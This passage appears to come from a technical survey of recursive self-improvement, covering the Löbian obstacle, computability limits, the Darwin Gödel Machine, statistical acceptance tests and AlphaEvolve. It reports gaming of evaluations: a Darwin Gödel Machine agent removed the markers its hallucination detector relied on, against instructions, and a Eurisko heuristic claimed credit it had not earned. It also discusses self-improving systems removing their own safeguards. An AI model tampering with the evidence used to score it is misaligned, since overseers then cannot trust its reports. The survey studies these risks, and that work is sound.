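Even Schmidhuber's example of a faster subroutine raises this problem. The rewritten machine finds the same further rewrites sooner, which helps only if those rewrites are useful. If the machine can't rule out that its system will approve a harmful rewrite, the faster subroutine could leave it worse off.

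However, the target theorem only compares two futures, and the machine uses the same formal system to approve rewrites in both. If a change leaves these later rewrites exactly as they were, any harm they do is the same in both futures and cancels out. For example, the machine could install the faster subroutine but hold back its results until the old one would have produced them, and give the saved time to the solver. It would then have to prove only that the solver benefits from the extra time. A machine that already earns the maximum reward can also delete its searcher, because there would then be no later rewrites to trust.

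These cases suggest that the machine can still make some changes to its searcher despite the obstacle, but they don't help when the new searcher would approve different rewrites from the old one. The machine could use a weaker system for the new searcher, but then it faces the same finite chain as A1. Its axioms about probability might also justify trust short of certainty, but someone would have to show that they support the proof the machine needs.

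### How much the obstacle matters

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff took the obstacle as a sign that a theory is missing. They didn't claim that it would prevent anyone from building AI. If the standard account of an agent that acts on proof implies that the agent can't approve its own copy, the account must lack something about how a rational agent trusts itself. Their technical solutions avoid the contradiction, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

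Critics doubt that the puzzle matters much for real systems, which they expect to accept successors after testing them and finding them reliable. People let an engineer design a machine without proof that all of the engineer's future conclusions will be true.

Defenders of the research answer that a self-improving program may change itself far more often than people replace their machines. If each change independently has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the program's goals, the goals have a 37% chance of surviving a million changes and practically no chance of surviving a billion. The defenders argue that ordinary evidence is too weak for risks that add up in this way, and that proof is the only known method strong enough.

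A reader replying to Payor suggested limiting the total risk by requiring a smaller chance of error for each new generation. If the first change has a risk of one in 1,000, the second one in 2,000, the third one in 4,000 and so on, the total never exceeds one in 500. But the evidence for each change then has to be twice as strong as for the one before, and tests soon can't provide evidence that strong. Payor worries about where the probabilities come from, because the safety of a chain of successors that relies on them depends on their accuracy.

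Other critics would keep part of the system fixed. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes agents that use a frozen model and can modify only the code around it and a small add-on that steers it. A statistical test must approve each change, and the risk of wrong approvals counts against a fixed total. Since the agent can't replace the test, it never has to decide whether to trust a new one. But the agent can only select among behaviours the frozen model already produces.

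Demski has moved some way towards the critics. He lost interest in the logical approach because he thinks results about probabilities can be strong enough and need tricks that look less suspicious. But he doesn't think a fixed meta level removes the question of self-trust. If nobody understands what a learning system has learned, nobody can rule out that part of it would try to change what its designers meant to keep fixed. Demski and colleagues therefore want to know whether a system would remove its own safeguards, even when its designers believe it can't.

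## Mathematical limits on self-improvement

The Löbian obstacle affects programs that require proof before they accept a successor. Other theorems apply to programs with any acceptance rule, including those that rely only on tests. Each theorem rests on assumptions that a real program may not meet, so a limit that sounds absolute may exclude very little.

### Rice's theorem and particular rewrites

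By Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, no procedure can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, such as giving the right answer for every input. The only exceptions are properties that hold for all programs or for none.

Suppose a checker could tell whether any proposed rewrite of the weather program forecasts as well as the present version. For any unrelated program H, one possible rewrite first runs H to the end, ignores the result, and then forecasts exactly as before. This rewrite is as accurate as the old version if H eventually stops, but it never produces a forecast if H runs for ever. The checker could therefore tell whether any program eventually stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

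The theorem rules out only a checker that always answers and is always right. It doesn't show that any particular rewrite is impossible to judge. An acceptance rule can reject every rewrite it can't judge, and it will then miss some good ones but never accept a bad one. Zhang and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to self-improvement and likewise conclude that any procedure that always gives a verdict must sometimes be wrong. Their result concerns only what a program computes, so it doesn't cover rewrites whose only benefit is speed.

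The theorem also matters less for a machine with a finite life, as Schmidhuber pointed out. If the weather program has a million steps in which to produce a forecast, the checker can run the rewrite for a million steps and see whether a forecast appears. But testing every input can take too long. A rewrite that takes 100 bits of input has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take 40 trillion years. A proof about this one rewrite may be much shorter, which is why the Gödel machine searches for proofs.

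Yampolskiy adds that people avoid the problem Rice's theorem poses for arbitrary programs when they design a program for a specific purpose. But they still have to test it, and he knew of no way for a system to test intelligence above its own level.

### Problems with no fastest program

Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem of 1967 shows that some problems have no fastest program, so a program that keeps getting faster may never reach a fastest version. One can construct a yes-or-no problem for which every program has an exponentially faster alternative. If the faster program takes t steps, the slower one takes at least 2ᵗ, for all but a finite number of inputs. The faster program also has an exponentially faster alternative, and so on without end.

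On any single input the speedups must end, because no program can take less than one step. The series of faster programs can still be endless because each one may be slow on a finite number of inputs, and these exceptions include larger and larger inputs further along the series.

A self-improving program working on such a problem would always have room to improve, but it might not be able to find the improvements. Blum showed in 1971 that no general procedure can take a program for a given problem and return one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs.

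The theorem is compatible with Hutter's factor of five because that factor applies only to programs that are provably correct and have a provable time limit that is quick to calculate. Hutter's algorithm is itself a program for Blum's problem, so there must be an exponentially faster one. That faster program must lack the necessary proofs, because otherwise Hutter's algorithm would find and use it.

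Blum's problems are artificial, and the endless series of speedups requires inputs that grow without limit. A machine that only receives inputs from a fixed, finite set could, with enough storage, look up the answers in a table, and no other program could be much faster.

### What a program can gain without input

Another argument concerns information. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked a mailing list for a model of recursive self-improvement in which agents get no outside advice and no outside test selects among random changes. According to Yampolskiy, Mahoney later defined a series of programs, each of which writes the next and does better than the last at a fixed goal, and proved that their complexity can grow only very slowly.

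Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, which Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* defines as the size of the shortest program that produces a given pattern. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because the shortest way to produce them is usually to list them.

Suppose program P₁ writes P₂, P₂ writes P₃, and so on, with no input and no random choices. Anyone who has P₁ can produce Pₙ by running the series and stopping at number n. A complete description of Pₙ therefore needs only P₁, the number n and a short instruction to run the series. Leaving out a few bits that separate these parts, this gives

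K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + c

K is the complexity and c is a constant for the instruction. Writing the number one million takes about 20 bits, so a million rewrites increase the complexity by at most about 20 bits plus c. For a billion rewrites, the limit is about 30 bits plus c.

Even under this limit, Pₙ can have a far longer program text than P₁ and run far faster. Checkers, for example, has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. A short program can play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end, though each move might take longer than anyone could wait. If the program first works out the best move in every position and stores the results in a table, its successor can look up each move at once. The table is enormous, but its complexity is tiny because the short program generates it. The successor therefore contains almost no new information but plays far better under a time limit.

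The same confusion of information with ability appears in a proof by contradiction Yampolskiy offers against self-improvement. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem. The proof holds only if "can't solve" means "can't solve in any amount of time". A program that can't solve a problem within an hour may spend a month rewriting itself and then solve every problem of that kind in a minute. A comment on the post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* makes the same point about the claim that a machine can build only machines it could already simulate. The new machine may run much faster than the simulation.

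The limit also disappears when the program receives input, because each bit from outside can add a bit to the complexity of later versions. A camera that delivers a million bits per second provides 86 billion bits in a day, compared with the 20 bits from a million rewrites. Most of those bits may be useless, but the limit no longer rules out learning. Random bits have the same effect, so the formula doesn't apply to Tierra or Avida, where mutations are random. It does apply to a program that works on mathematics alone, but such a program can still keep discovering theorems, since they all follow from a short list of axioms.

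### Where growth could stop

Yampolskiy also looks for upper limits on how far a program could improve. Some are physical, since any computer needs matter and energy, and signals can't travel faster than light. Others come from the problems themselves. Once a program plays checkers perfectly, more intelligence can't improve its play, and some problems can't be solved by any program. A self-improving program might stop well below these limits because it becomes too complex to understand itself, or because harmless-looking bugs accumulate until they damage its judgement of later versions.

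In his 2012 article "Can Intelligence Explode?", Hutter distinguishes gains in speed from gains in intelligence. If intelligence means average success across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more, his AIXI has the highest possible score. Successively better programs can approach that maximum but never pass it. As with Good's machines, the maximum can still be far above human ability. Yampolskiy thinks current systems are probably so far from any limit that even a self-improvement process that eventually stops could produce what people would call superintelligence.

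He goes further and suggests that all self-improving systems aiming at superintelligence might end up as the same program. He argues that if intelligence has an upper limit, several systems will reach it, shorten their code to gain speed and arrive at the shortest program with that level of ability. He accepts that the argument fails if intelligence has no limit or if several equally short programs reach that limit. Shorter code may also not be faster. In checkers, the short program is hopelessly slow and the fast one needs a gigantic table. No general procedure can find the shortest program with a given behaviour either, so the systems might never detect that their code could be shorter.

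### A model with a perfect score

None of these limits specifies how quickly a program could improve before reaching it. Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, studies this with a simplified model. The model has a finite set of programs, one of which is the target. Each program writes other programs with fixed probabilities. The system runs its current program to write a new one, then keeps whichever of the two has the lower score.

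The score is the number of steps the system can expect to take from a program to the target. In Wang's example, the target is p₁, and the other three programs write as follows:

- p₂ writes p₁ with a probability of 75%, and otherwise p₃.
- p₃ writes each of the four programs with a probability of 25%.
- p₄ writes p₂ with a probability of 58%, and otherwise another copy of itself.

From p₂, the system needs 1/0.75 steps on average, or about 1.33, since it rejects p₃ as worse. Program p₃ has a score of 2.67 because it can write p₂ as well as the target. If it could reach the target only by writing it directly, it would need 4 steps. Program p₄ can't write the target, but its score is only 3.06 because it often writes p₂.

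This score measures a program by what it leads to, which is what the fully rewritable weather program needed. Wang proves that one can always calculate such scores consistently by starting from the target and adding the other programs in order of distance from it.

Wang then simulated random sets of up to 2²⁰ programs, about a million. The starting program was equally likely to write any program, while each of the others could write only 10 to 100 different ones. The expected number of steps to the target rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the set's size, so each doubling of the set added about the same number of steps. Random guessing would take about a million attempts in the largest set. In 100 test runs on one such set, the system always found the target.

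Wang observes the logarithmic pattern in simulations but doesn't prove it. The pattern also depends partly on how the simulation connects the programs. If each program can write about 55 others, chosen at random, there are 55⁴, or about nine million, four-step routes, so most programs are only a few steps from the target. Real programs may be connected very differently, since most random changes to working code break it.

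The larger problem is that calculating the score requires knowing the target in advance. Wang points out that the calculation takes longer than trying every program. The model therefore shows that self-improvement can be fast if the program is given a reliable guide to future improvements and does not have to compute it. Wang suggests scoring programs on sample programming tasks instead, but leaves open how well the system would work with noisy or biased scores.

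### When a learner outgrows its data

An imperfect score can slow a program down or even leave it unable to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) show in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that this can happen through a series of changes that each look like an improvement.

Suppose a program calculates a polynomial in a single air-pressure reading x and predicts rain if the result is positive. With the formula a + bx, it can only separate wet from dry readings at one cutoff pressure. Adding terms in x², x³ and higher powers allows more complicated patterns. If the program has records for 20 days with different readings, a polynomial with powers up to x¹⁹ can match them perfectly, even if somebody decided which days to mark as wet by tossing a coin. A perfect match is therefore no evidence that the program can predict tomorrow's weather. A program that adds another term whenever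 this improves its match to the records can reach this point through small steps that seem sensible.

In learning theory, the VC dimension measures how flexible a set of formulas is. It is the largest number of points that the formulas can label yes or no in every possible combination. For polynomials up to xᵈ, it is d + 1. The main theorem is that a self-modifying learner keeps its general guarantee of learning from enough data if and only if the VC dimension of all the formulas it could ever reach, taken together, stays below some fixed limit.

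The words "taken together" matter because a learner might hold only one formula at a time but be able to replace it with any other. Such a learner has no flexibility at any given moment, but over time it can match any set of records. Changing only how the learner searches a fixed set of formulas does not cause this problem, because the set stays the same.

As a safeguard, Wang, Dorchen and Jin require each change to improve results on separate data by a set margin and to keep the program's flexibility below a cap that depends on the amount of training data.

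The theorem assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, which isn't true for a program whose actions affect what it sees next. The guarantee must also hold for every possible source of data, including the most misleading, so a program that loses it can still learn well from real data. Large neural networks, for example, can memorize random labels but often predict well when the labels are real. The learner in the theorem also accepts a change that raises its utility immediately, whereas a Gödel machine counts later reward as well.

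### When a program can do without its teacher

A learner with a reliable teacher avoids some of this trouble, but it has to determine when it can stop asking. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) works out when a program can determine with certainty that it will answer every future question correctly without its teacher.

In one example, the questions are whole numbers written in binary. A hidden rule selects some of the last three digits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the selected digits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the rule selects the last two digits. The program queries 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110, and the teacher answers 0, 1 and 1. A rule that selects only the first of the three digits would give the same answers. The third query didn't help because the first two answers already determined the third. If the program queries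 1 (001) instead of 6, only one rule remains, and the program can answer for every number without the teacher.

Lu proves that a program can always reach this point with the fewest possible questions, even if it rewrites its own method of choosing them. A fixed check must reject any question whose answer already follows from earlier ones. The program also has to know in advance that only the last three digits matter, and Lu shows that no general procedure can extract such knowledge from arbitrary code. A digit might matter only if some other program eventually stops, so determining whether it matters would require solving Turing's halting problem.

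Without this knowledge, a program has to rely on tests. In one of Lu's experiments, a program stopped using its teacher once its predictions had stopped changing. In 193 of 600 trials, its error rate at that point was above the 2% target.

Lu's theory also addresses an old doubt about whether self-modification adds anything. In *A model of RSI*, a 2008 exchange about a small self-improving program by Mahoney, one participant called self-modification an illusion because the changing code can always be treated as data for a fixed program. Lu similarly proves that a program that revises itself only by computation never becomes able to solve a problem that was beyond every program with the same resources, even if it revises its method of revision. But this classification ignores time and memory, so a program that needs a century to solve a problem belongs to the same class as one that needs a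 second. Lu does not claim any limit on practical improvement.

### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues recently proposed a threshold similar to von Neumann's threshold of complexity. They suggest that lasting self-improvement requires a program that can simulate itself, judge the result and edit its own code accordingly. Below this "introspection threshold", they expect errors to build up and progress to stall. They call the threshold a conjecture, but they also prove several theorems about programs of this kind.

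According to one theorem, a program that can make every possible edit to itself must contain a description of its whole code. The proof uses the edit that changes nothing, which requires the program to produce its complete text and therefore to have a way to generate it. The theorem assumes that nothing outside the program supplies the code. An ordinary program can read its own file from a disk, so it doesn't need a built-in description. A program can also make useful changes without access to all of its code, as PRODIGY did by improving only its rules.

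According to another theorem, such a program can eventually turn itself into any other program. By the paper's own definitions, however, each program has exactly one successor, determined by its current code, so it follows a single path and can't reach every other program. The proof avoids this problem by giving the program a new editing routine chosen to produce the desired result. This routine goes through all possible texts in order, so reaching a particular 1,000-bit text could take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the theorem that no safety rule in a program's own code is guaranteed to last. Some possible editing routine would remove the rule, but a particular program might never remove it.

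The paper's boldest claim is that its introspective programs are equivalent to Gödel machines and share their global optimality. This holds only for what Zhang and colleagues call "aligned" programs. To align a program, they replace its methods of proposing and judging changes with the Gödel machine's proof search and proof check, and add the Gödel machine's axioms and utility function. The two systems then make the same rewrites because they find and accept them by the same rule. The result gives no guarantee for an introspective program that tests its changes or judges them by a short simulation. Aligned programs also share the weakness of Schmidhuber's theorem, which assumes that the axioms are consistent but needs them to be sound.

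## Proof or test, and how a system decides what to keep

The mathematical limits leave a self-improving program a great deal of room to improve, but whether it does depends on which changes it keeps. The designs covered so far use very different rules for deciding this.

| Design | A change stays if | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program | the new polynomial wins a game against the old one | a lucky win |
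| Tierra and the random soups | the changed program survives and copies itself | whether it can do anything else |
| Genetic programming | the new program scores well on a chosen task | steps that pay off only later |
| Eurisko | its worth score stays high and Lenat doesn't remove it | credit that a heuristic didn't earn |
| Soar | always | the time it takes to check the new rule |
| PRODIGY | the new rule saves more time in training than it costs | later problems that differ from the training problems |
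| Success-story algorithm | reward has come faster since the change than before it | reward that rose for another reason |
| OOPS | the new program solves the task | whether it will help with later tasks |
| Gödel machine | a proof shows that the change is better than continuing the search | good changes without a proof, and errors in the axioms |
| Tiling agents | a proof shows that the successor will achieve the goal | safe successors, even an exact copy in the simplest version |
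| Seed AI | a component does better on the programmers' measures | a gain in one ability that weakens another |

Most of these rules are tests of some kind, and Eurisko's also relied on Lenat's judgement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that current systems still need better ways to evaluate themselves.

### What a proof covers and what a test covers

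Suppose a program finds the midpoint of two whole numbers by adding them and halving the sum. A line of algebra proves that this works for every pair, including pairs nobody will ever test. But many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, and sums above the maximum of 2,147,483,647 wrap round to negative numbers. The midpoint of 1.5 billion and 1.6 billion then comes out as about minus 597 million. The algebra is correct, but its axioms describe ordinary numbers instead of the computer's. If the axioms described the hardware accurately, as the Gödel machine's do, the proof would fail and reveal the fault.

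A million tests on numbers below a billion would miss the fault too, because none of the sums would be large enough to trigger it. But a single test on two larger numbers would expose it, even if the tester knew nothing about how the computer stores numbers. A test needs no axioms because it runs on the real machine, but it covers only the cases it samples.

Nobody has suitable axioms for programs built around language models. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that receives extra tools. Whether a tool helps depends on the model's training and on the task, and a tool designed for one set-up may confuse the agent in another, so the only practical way to find out is to test it.

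### Twenty useless changes

When many changes are tested, a useless one can look like an improvement by chance. Suppose a coding agent's success on each task is like a fair coin toss. Somebody tries 20 useless changes to the agent and tests each version on 200 tasks. A version solves 100 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of about 7 tasks, or 3.5 percentage points. The best of 20 such results lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the change with the highest score appears to improve the agent by about 6.6 points. With only 60 tasks, the apparent improvement would be about 12 points.

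Real agents solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so their scores vary less by chance. If an agent has a 90% chance of solving each task in one half of the test and a 10% chance for each task in the other half, the best of 20 useless changes will appear to raise its score by about 4 points.

Testing the winner again on fresh tasks corrects the error, because its expected score on them is still 50%. But if the system uses the same fresh tasks to choose among many winners, the best score will again tend to be too high.

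### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with tests on programming tasks. It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a frozen model (a trained language model whose weights never change) and a scaffold, the code, prompts and tools around the model. The first scaffold has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round has four steps:

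1. The system picks a parent from its archive of earlier agents.
2. A model reads the parent's test records and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent implements the proposal in its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 tasks. If the child can still edit code, it takes 50 more, and the most promising agents take 200.

The archive keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Scores matter mainly in the choice of parents. The probability of choosing an agent is proportional to

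1 / [ (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × (1 + c) ]

where s is its score and c is the number of its children. Among agents without children, one that scores 50% is about four times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 30%. Once the better agent has four children, the weaker one is slightly more likely.

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source Python projects. An agent has to change the code so that it passes tests the agent can't see. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best score on a subset of these tasks rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The agents had learned to replace single passages instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%.

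Two comparison runs on SWE-bench each left out part of the design. When the first agent made all the edits, so that improved agents never edited themselves, the best score was 39%. When the system kept no archive and always edited its latest working version, the best score was 23%. The archive also preserved two of the winning agent's ancestors that had scored lower than their parents. A rule that kept only immediate improvements would have rejected both, just as it would have rejected the harmful mutation that led to EQU in Avida.

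Chance selection can't explain most of a 30-point rise, and the improvement carried over to other tests. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first scaffold solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

The procedure that picks parents and maintains the archive stays fixed, although later systems can edit their own improvement procedure, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes.

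### Whether failures direct the edits

The proposals usually start from one task that the parent failed. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) uses the system's public logs to test whether an edit helps most with that task, as one might expect. For these edits, the system picks the task at random from the parent's failures, so the other failures are a natural comparison group.

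Across six runs, 145 edits qualified for the analysis, and 12 of them repaired the task that had prompted them. If it made no difference which failure the model saw, 16.4 such repairs would be expected. The repair rate was 8.3% for the tasks that prompted the edits and 11.6% for the parent's other failures, a difference that could easily be chance. If seeing a failure had raised its repair rate by 8 percentage points, the test would have had an 89% chance of detecting it.

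The feedback may still be useful. The prompt asks for a general improvement, and an edit that helps equally with every failure doesn't count as directed. Early in one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent replace a range of lines instead of a whole file.

In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. Rong He simulated this run with edits whose average effect was zero, and selection still raised the best score to 51% in the median simulation, against 50% in the real run. Unlike the 20 useless changes, the simulated edits had good and bad effects, and the archive let the good ones build up. The simulation takes its settings from the real runs, so it shows that selection among undirected edits could explain the rise, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

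Judging from the logs, agents that edited themselves may have done better than the fixed editor because more of their attempts produced a working agent: 49% on SWE-bench, against 33% for the fixed editor. There was no sign that better agents made more valuable edits.

Controlled experiments with small models gave a different result on directed repair. When Qwen3-4B revised its own instructions, it repaired a failed question 20 percentage points more often after seeing that failure than after seeing a similar one. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points and could have been due to chance.

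An edit can fix the failure it targets and still make the system worse overall. In an earlier experiment, Qwen3-4B's edits fixed 52% of the questions they targeted, compared with 27% of the model's other failures, but lowered the overall score by 19 points on average. Many of the edits rewrote an instruction about the length and format of answers. An acceptance rule that checked only the original failure would have kept many of these edits.

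### Gamed tests and faulty tests

The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine also tried to use it to reduce hallucination, in which a model claims to have used a tool when it hasn't. They scored agents with a detector that looked for special markers in the records of tool use. One agent got a high score by removing the markers, against its instructions. Like Eurisko's credit-claiming heuristic, it tampered with the evidence used to score it.

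A test can also mislead without any tampering. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the o3 model didn't solve them consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description left out.

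These faults mostly make correct solutions fail, so a self-improving agent could discard a good change. They also reward an agent that guesses or remembers the hidden details. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks, so it must have seen those tasks in training. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, parents and children used the same model, so memory alone doesn't explain why the children improved. But an edit could raise the score by helping the model recall a repair.

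OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best models' score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that benchmark in a similar way.

### Judging a variant by its descendants

An agent's own score may be a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and others therefore designed the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), which evaluates an agent by its clade, the agent together with all its descendants. They call the measure clade-level metaproductivity.

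Suppose each agent attempts 60 tasks. Agent A solves 30, and its two children solve 20 and 22. Agent B solves 24, but its two children solve 33 and 36. A's clade (A and its children) solves 72 of 180 tasks, or 40%, and B's solves 93, or about 52%, so B is the more promising parent.

The system also has to allow for luck. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, describe how it does this. For each agent, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 from a distribution with the average

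(1 + successes in the clade) / (2 + all results in the clade)

and the agent with the highest draw becomes the next parent. When a clade has many results, the draws stay close to this average. When it has few, they vary widely, so a new agent sometimes gets a chance before there is much evidence about it.

Darzi and colleagues compared this rule with one that ranked proposed edits only by the parent's own score. Judging by the clade did better in all four combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.9 to 3.6 points on tasks that neither method had used for selection. The other method used most of its tests for calibration, so the difference may not be due only to the ranking rule.

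The clade measure resembles the Gödel machine's target theorem, which also counts the effects of later rewrites. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and his co-authors proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate that value from the descendants it has produced so far.

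### A fixed budget for mistakes

A statistical test can limit how often the system keeps a useless change by luck, but the limit has to cover the whole series of changes. If each useless change has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%.

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (October 2025) proposed a single error budget for the whole series of tests. With a budget of 5%, the allowed chance of a wrong approval could start at 2.5% and halve with each test, as in the suggestion made to Payor. The chance of at least one wrong approval then stays within 5% over any number of changes, even if the outcome of one test influences which change the system tries next.

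One of the schedules that Wu and colleagues give shrinks more slowly, dividing the 5% by k(k + 1) for test number k. The allowances are 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on, and they also add up to 5%. One of their formulas gives a number of tasks that is enough to approve a real 5-point improvement with a probability of at least 80%:

| Test number | Tasks with halving | Tasks with the slower schedule |
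|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| 10 | 15,600 | 13,100 |
| 100 | 76,400 | 18,200 |

The number of tasks needed grows far more slowly than the allowance shrinks. The formula is conservative, and other tests may need fewer tasks, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500. The system can repeatedly draw tasks at random from those 500, but the result then holds only for that set.

The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 95%, every approved change is a real improvement on the chosen measure. It rests on several assumptions:

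- The system collects fresh results for each test after it has fixed the candidate.
- The measure and the mix of tasks stay the same.
- The version it installs is the one it tested.
- No change can alter the test, its data or the record of the budget.

The statistical Gödel machine's guarantee doesn't ensure progress, since a system that rejects every change also satisfies it. It covers less than the Gödel machine's target theorem, which compares everything expected to follow from making a change now with everything expected to follow from not making it. A statistical Gödel machine would have rejected the two lower-scoring ancestors of the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent.

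Without such a rule, mistakes are common. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 series of changes to the settings of a numerical calculation. When the system accepted any change that did better on eight sample tasks, 76.5% of the series included at least one change that brought no real improvement.

Checking the results as they arrive is also risky, because a system that stops as soon as the new version is ahead will approve many useless changes. An anytime-valid test allows a check after every task, and works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and stakes half of the current total on each task. The total grows by half if only the new version solves the task, falls by half if only the old version does, and otherwise stays the same. The system approves the change if the total reaches 40 dollars. When the change is useless, the bets aren't in the gambler's favour, and the chance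 of ever reaching 40 dollars is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. Ten wins without a loss would bring the total to almost 58 dollars, enough to approve the change.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, from July 2026, builds on this approach and records each decision and the share of the budget it used in a certificate. It also shows that one schedule that looks safe would use 1.69 times the permitted total. The harder problem is that an edit can change the situations the agent encounters, and so the conditions of later tests. The design includes a correction for this, but it remains a conjecture that the guarantee still holds. The test for edits to the agent's own code took so much time that the researchers left it out of their live experiments on software tasks.

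## Which early ideas are at work in today's systems

Most self-improving systems of 2025 and 2026 consist of a language model and ordinary code around it. Some descend from an early design, some were inspired by one, and others only resemble one. The difference matters because a theorem about an early design applies to a later system only if that system meets the theorem's assumptions.

### Program search with a learned guide

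Universal search usually bases a program's initial probability on its length alone, so it spends almost all its time on nonsense. A language model can supply much better initial probabilities. Suppose the next improvement to a program is one line of 60 characters. At 8 bits per character, universal search gives that line a probability of 2⁻⁴⁸⁰. A language model might write it as 15 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 70%, the whole line has a probability of about 1 in 200.

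AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models in this way. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the results (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). In each round, the system takes a program from its database and shows it to a Gemini model together with other programs and their scores. The model proposes an edit, and the system scores the edited program and stores it.

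AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices that takes 48 multiplications of single numbers and works for complex numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen published a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it on 4 × 4 matrices divided into blocks takes 7 × 7, or 49. AlphaEvolve's method also works on blocks, so the saving grows with the size of the matrices. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, it takes about 255 million multiplications, compared with 282 million for Strassen's.

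AlphaEvolve found the method with 48 multiplications by improving a program that searches for such methods. It started with a standard program that uses gradient descent and improved it through 15 edits, which included adding random noise and changing the error measure. AlphaEvolve thus improved a search method, but not the one it was using itself.

In comparison runs, AlphaEvolve did worse when its model always saw the original program instead of improved ones, and when the system used only a small model. Building on earlier edits and using a stronger model therefore both helped. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system with smaller models, needed millions of samples from its model, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. Better models may not explain the whole difference, because AlphaEvolve also gives its models more information.

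AlphaEvolve descends directly from genetic programming. Novikov and colleagues describe it as part of that tradition, with a language model replacing handwritten rules for changing and recombining programs. It only resembles universal search. It doesn't allocate running time in proportion to a program's probability, so Levin's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

People still decide what counts as success. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) says that the user typically provides the scoring function, or "fitness function". Writing a good one can be difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Lenat did similar work for Eurisko when he reviewed its heuristics after each night's run, but AlphaEvolve's users put their judgement into code that can score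 thousands of programs without them.

### An editable improvement procedure

AlphaEvolve can also improve a small part of its own procedure, the instructions in its prompts, while the rest of its loop stays fixed. The language model suggests these instructions, and they evolve in a separate database, much like the second population in Schmidhuber's Meta-GP. Without this feature, AlphaEvolve did worse at finding methods for matrix multiplication.

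Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) cite the Gödel machine as the inspiration for *Gödel Agent*, which can read and replace its own Python code while running, including the part that makes the changes. Unlike the Gödel machine, it doesn't prove that a change will help before making it. A language model decides what to change after seeing how the current version scores on sample tasks.

Gödel Agent started with a simple method that has the model reason step by step. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, this method scored 28.0% with GPT-3.5, and the final agent scored 64.2%. Meta Agent Search, which designs agents with a fixed procedure, scored 53.4%. On three other benchmarks, Gödel Agent beat Meta Agent Search by 1.5 points or less. A version without restrictions reached 90.6% on MGSM, mainly because it had started calling stronger models such as GPT-4o.

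Yin and colleagues ran 100 further trials on MGSM. Performance fell temporarily in 92 of them, and 14 ended with a worse agent than they started with. Four stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken the code it used to improve itself. Eurisko had a worse record, since its edits to its control loop always led to bugs. Gödel Agent and Meta Agent Search differ in several ways, so comparing the two doesn't show how much Gödel Agent gained from being able to edit its improvement procedure.

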